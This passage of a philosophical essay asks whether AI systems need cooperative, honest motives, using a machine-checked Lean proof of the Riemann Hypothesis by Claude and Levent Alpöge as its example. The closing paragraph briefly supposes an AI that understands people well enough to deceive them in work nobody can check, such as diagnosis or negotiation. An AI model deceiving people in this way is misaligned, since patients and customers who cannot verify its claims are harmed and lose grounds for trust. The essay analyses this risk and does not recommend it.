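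The honesty problem hardly arises for a proof like this. Somebody still has to confirm that a Lean proof proves the intended statement, but nobody has to trust its author about the steps. In the earlier example, it wouldn't matter how many of the speaker's messages were true if a computer could reject every false one. A system without any cooperative motive could therefore make great discoveries in mathematics, and perhaps in other fields where machines can check the results.

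One reply is that people supplied the cooperation. Riemann posed the problem in 1859. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both the hypothesis and the written mathematics that language models learn from depended on shared intentionality, because people had to teach one another, correct one another's mistakes and agree on what their symbols meant.

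The reply is right about the history, but it doesn't show that the machine itself needs these abilities, since people can use a library they could never have written. The reply does suggest that a system without these abilities might depend on people for its goals and for reliable knowledge to build on. That dependence would matter more if AI systems had to maintain a body of knowledge by themselves, because they would then have to solve the honesty problem among themselves for any claims a computer couldn't check.

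The proof also doesn't show that a system with no social abilities could have found it. Language models such as Claude learn from text about people as well as from mathematics, which may have helped Claude follow Alpöge's guidance. A stronger test would use a system trained only on formal mathematics, which would have had no chance to learn about other minds.

Many kinds of work don't produce results that a machine can check. A doctor's patients can't verify a diagnosis, and a negotiator has to make promises that the other side believes. An AI system that does such work needs to understand what people know and want. It doesn't necessarily need to want them to have true beliefs, since understanding people well also makes it possible to mislead them. Partner choice may offer some protection, because customers can leave a developer whose model deceives them, but only if they find out.
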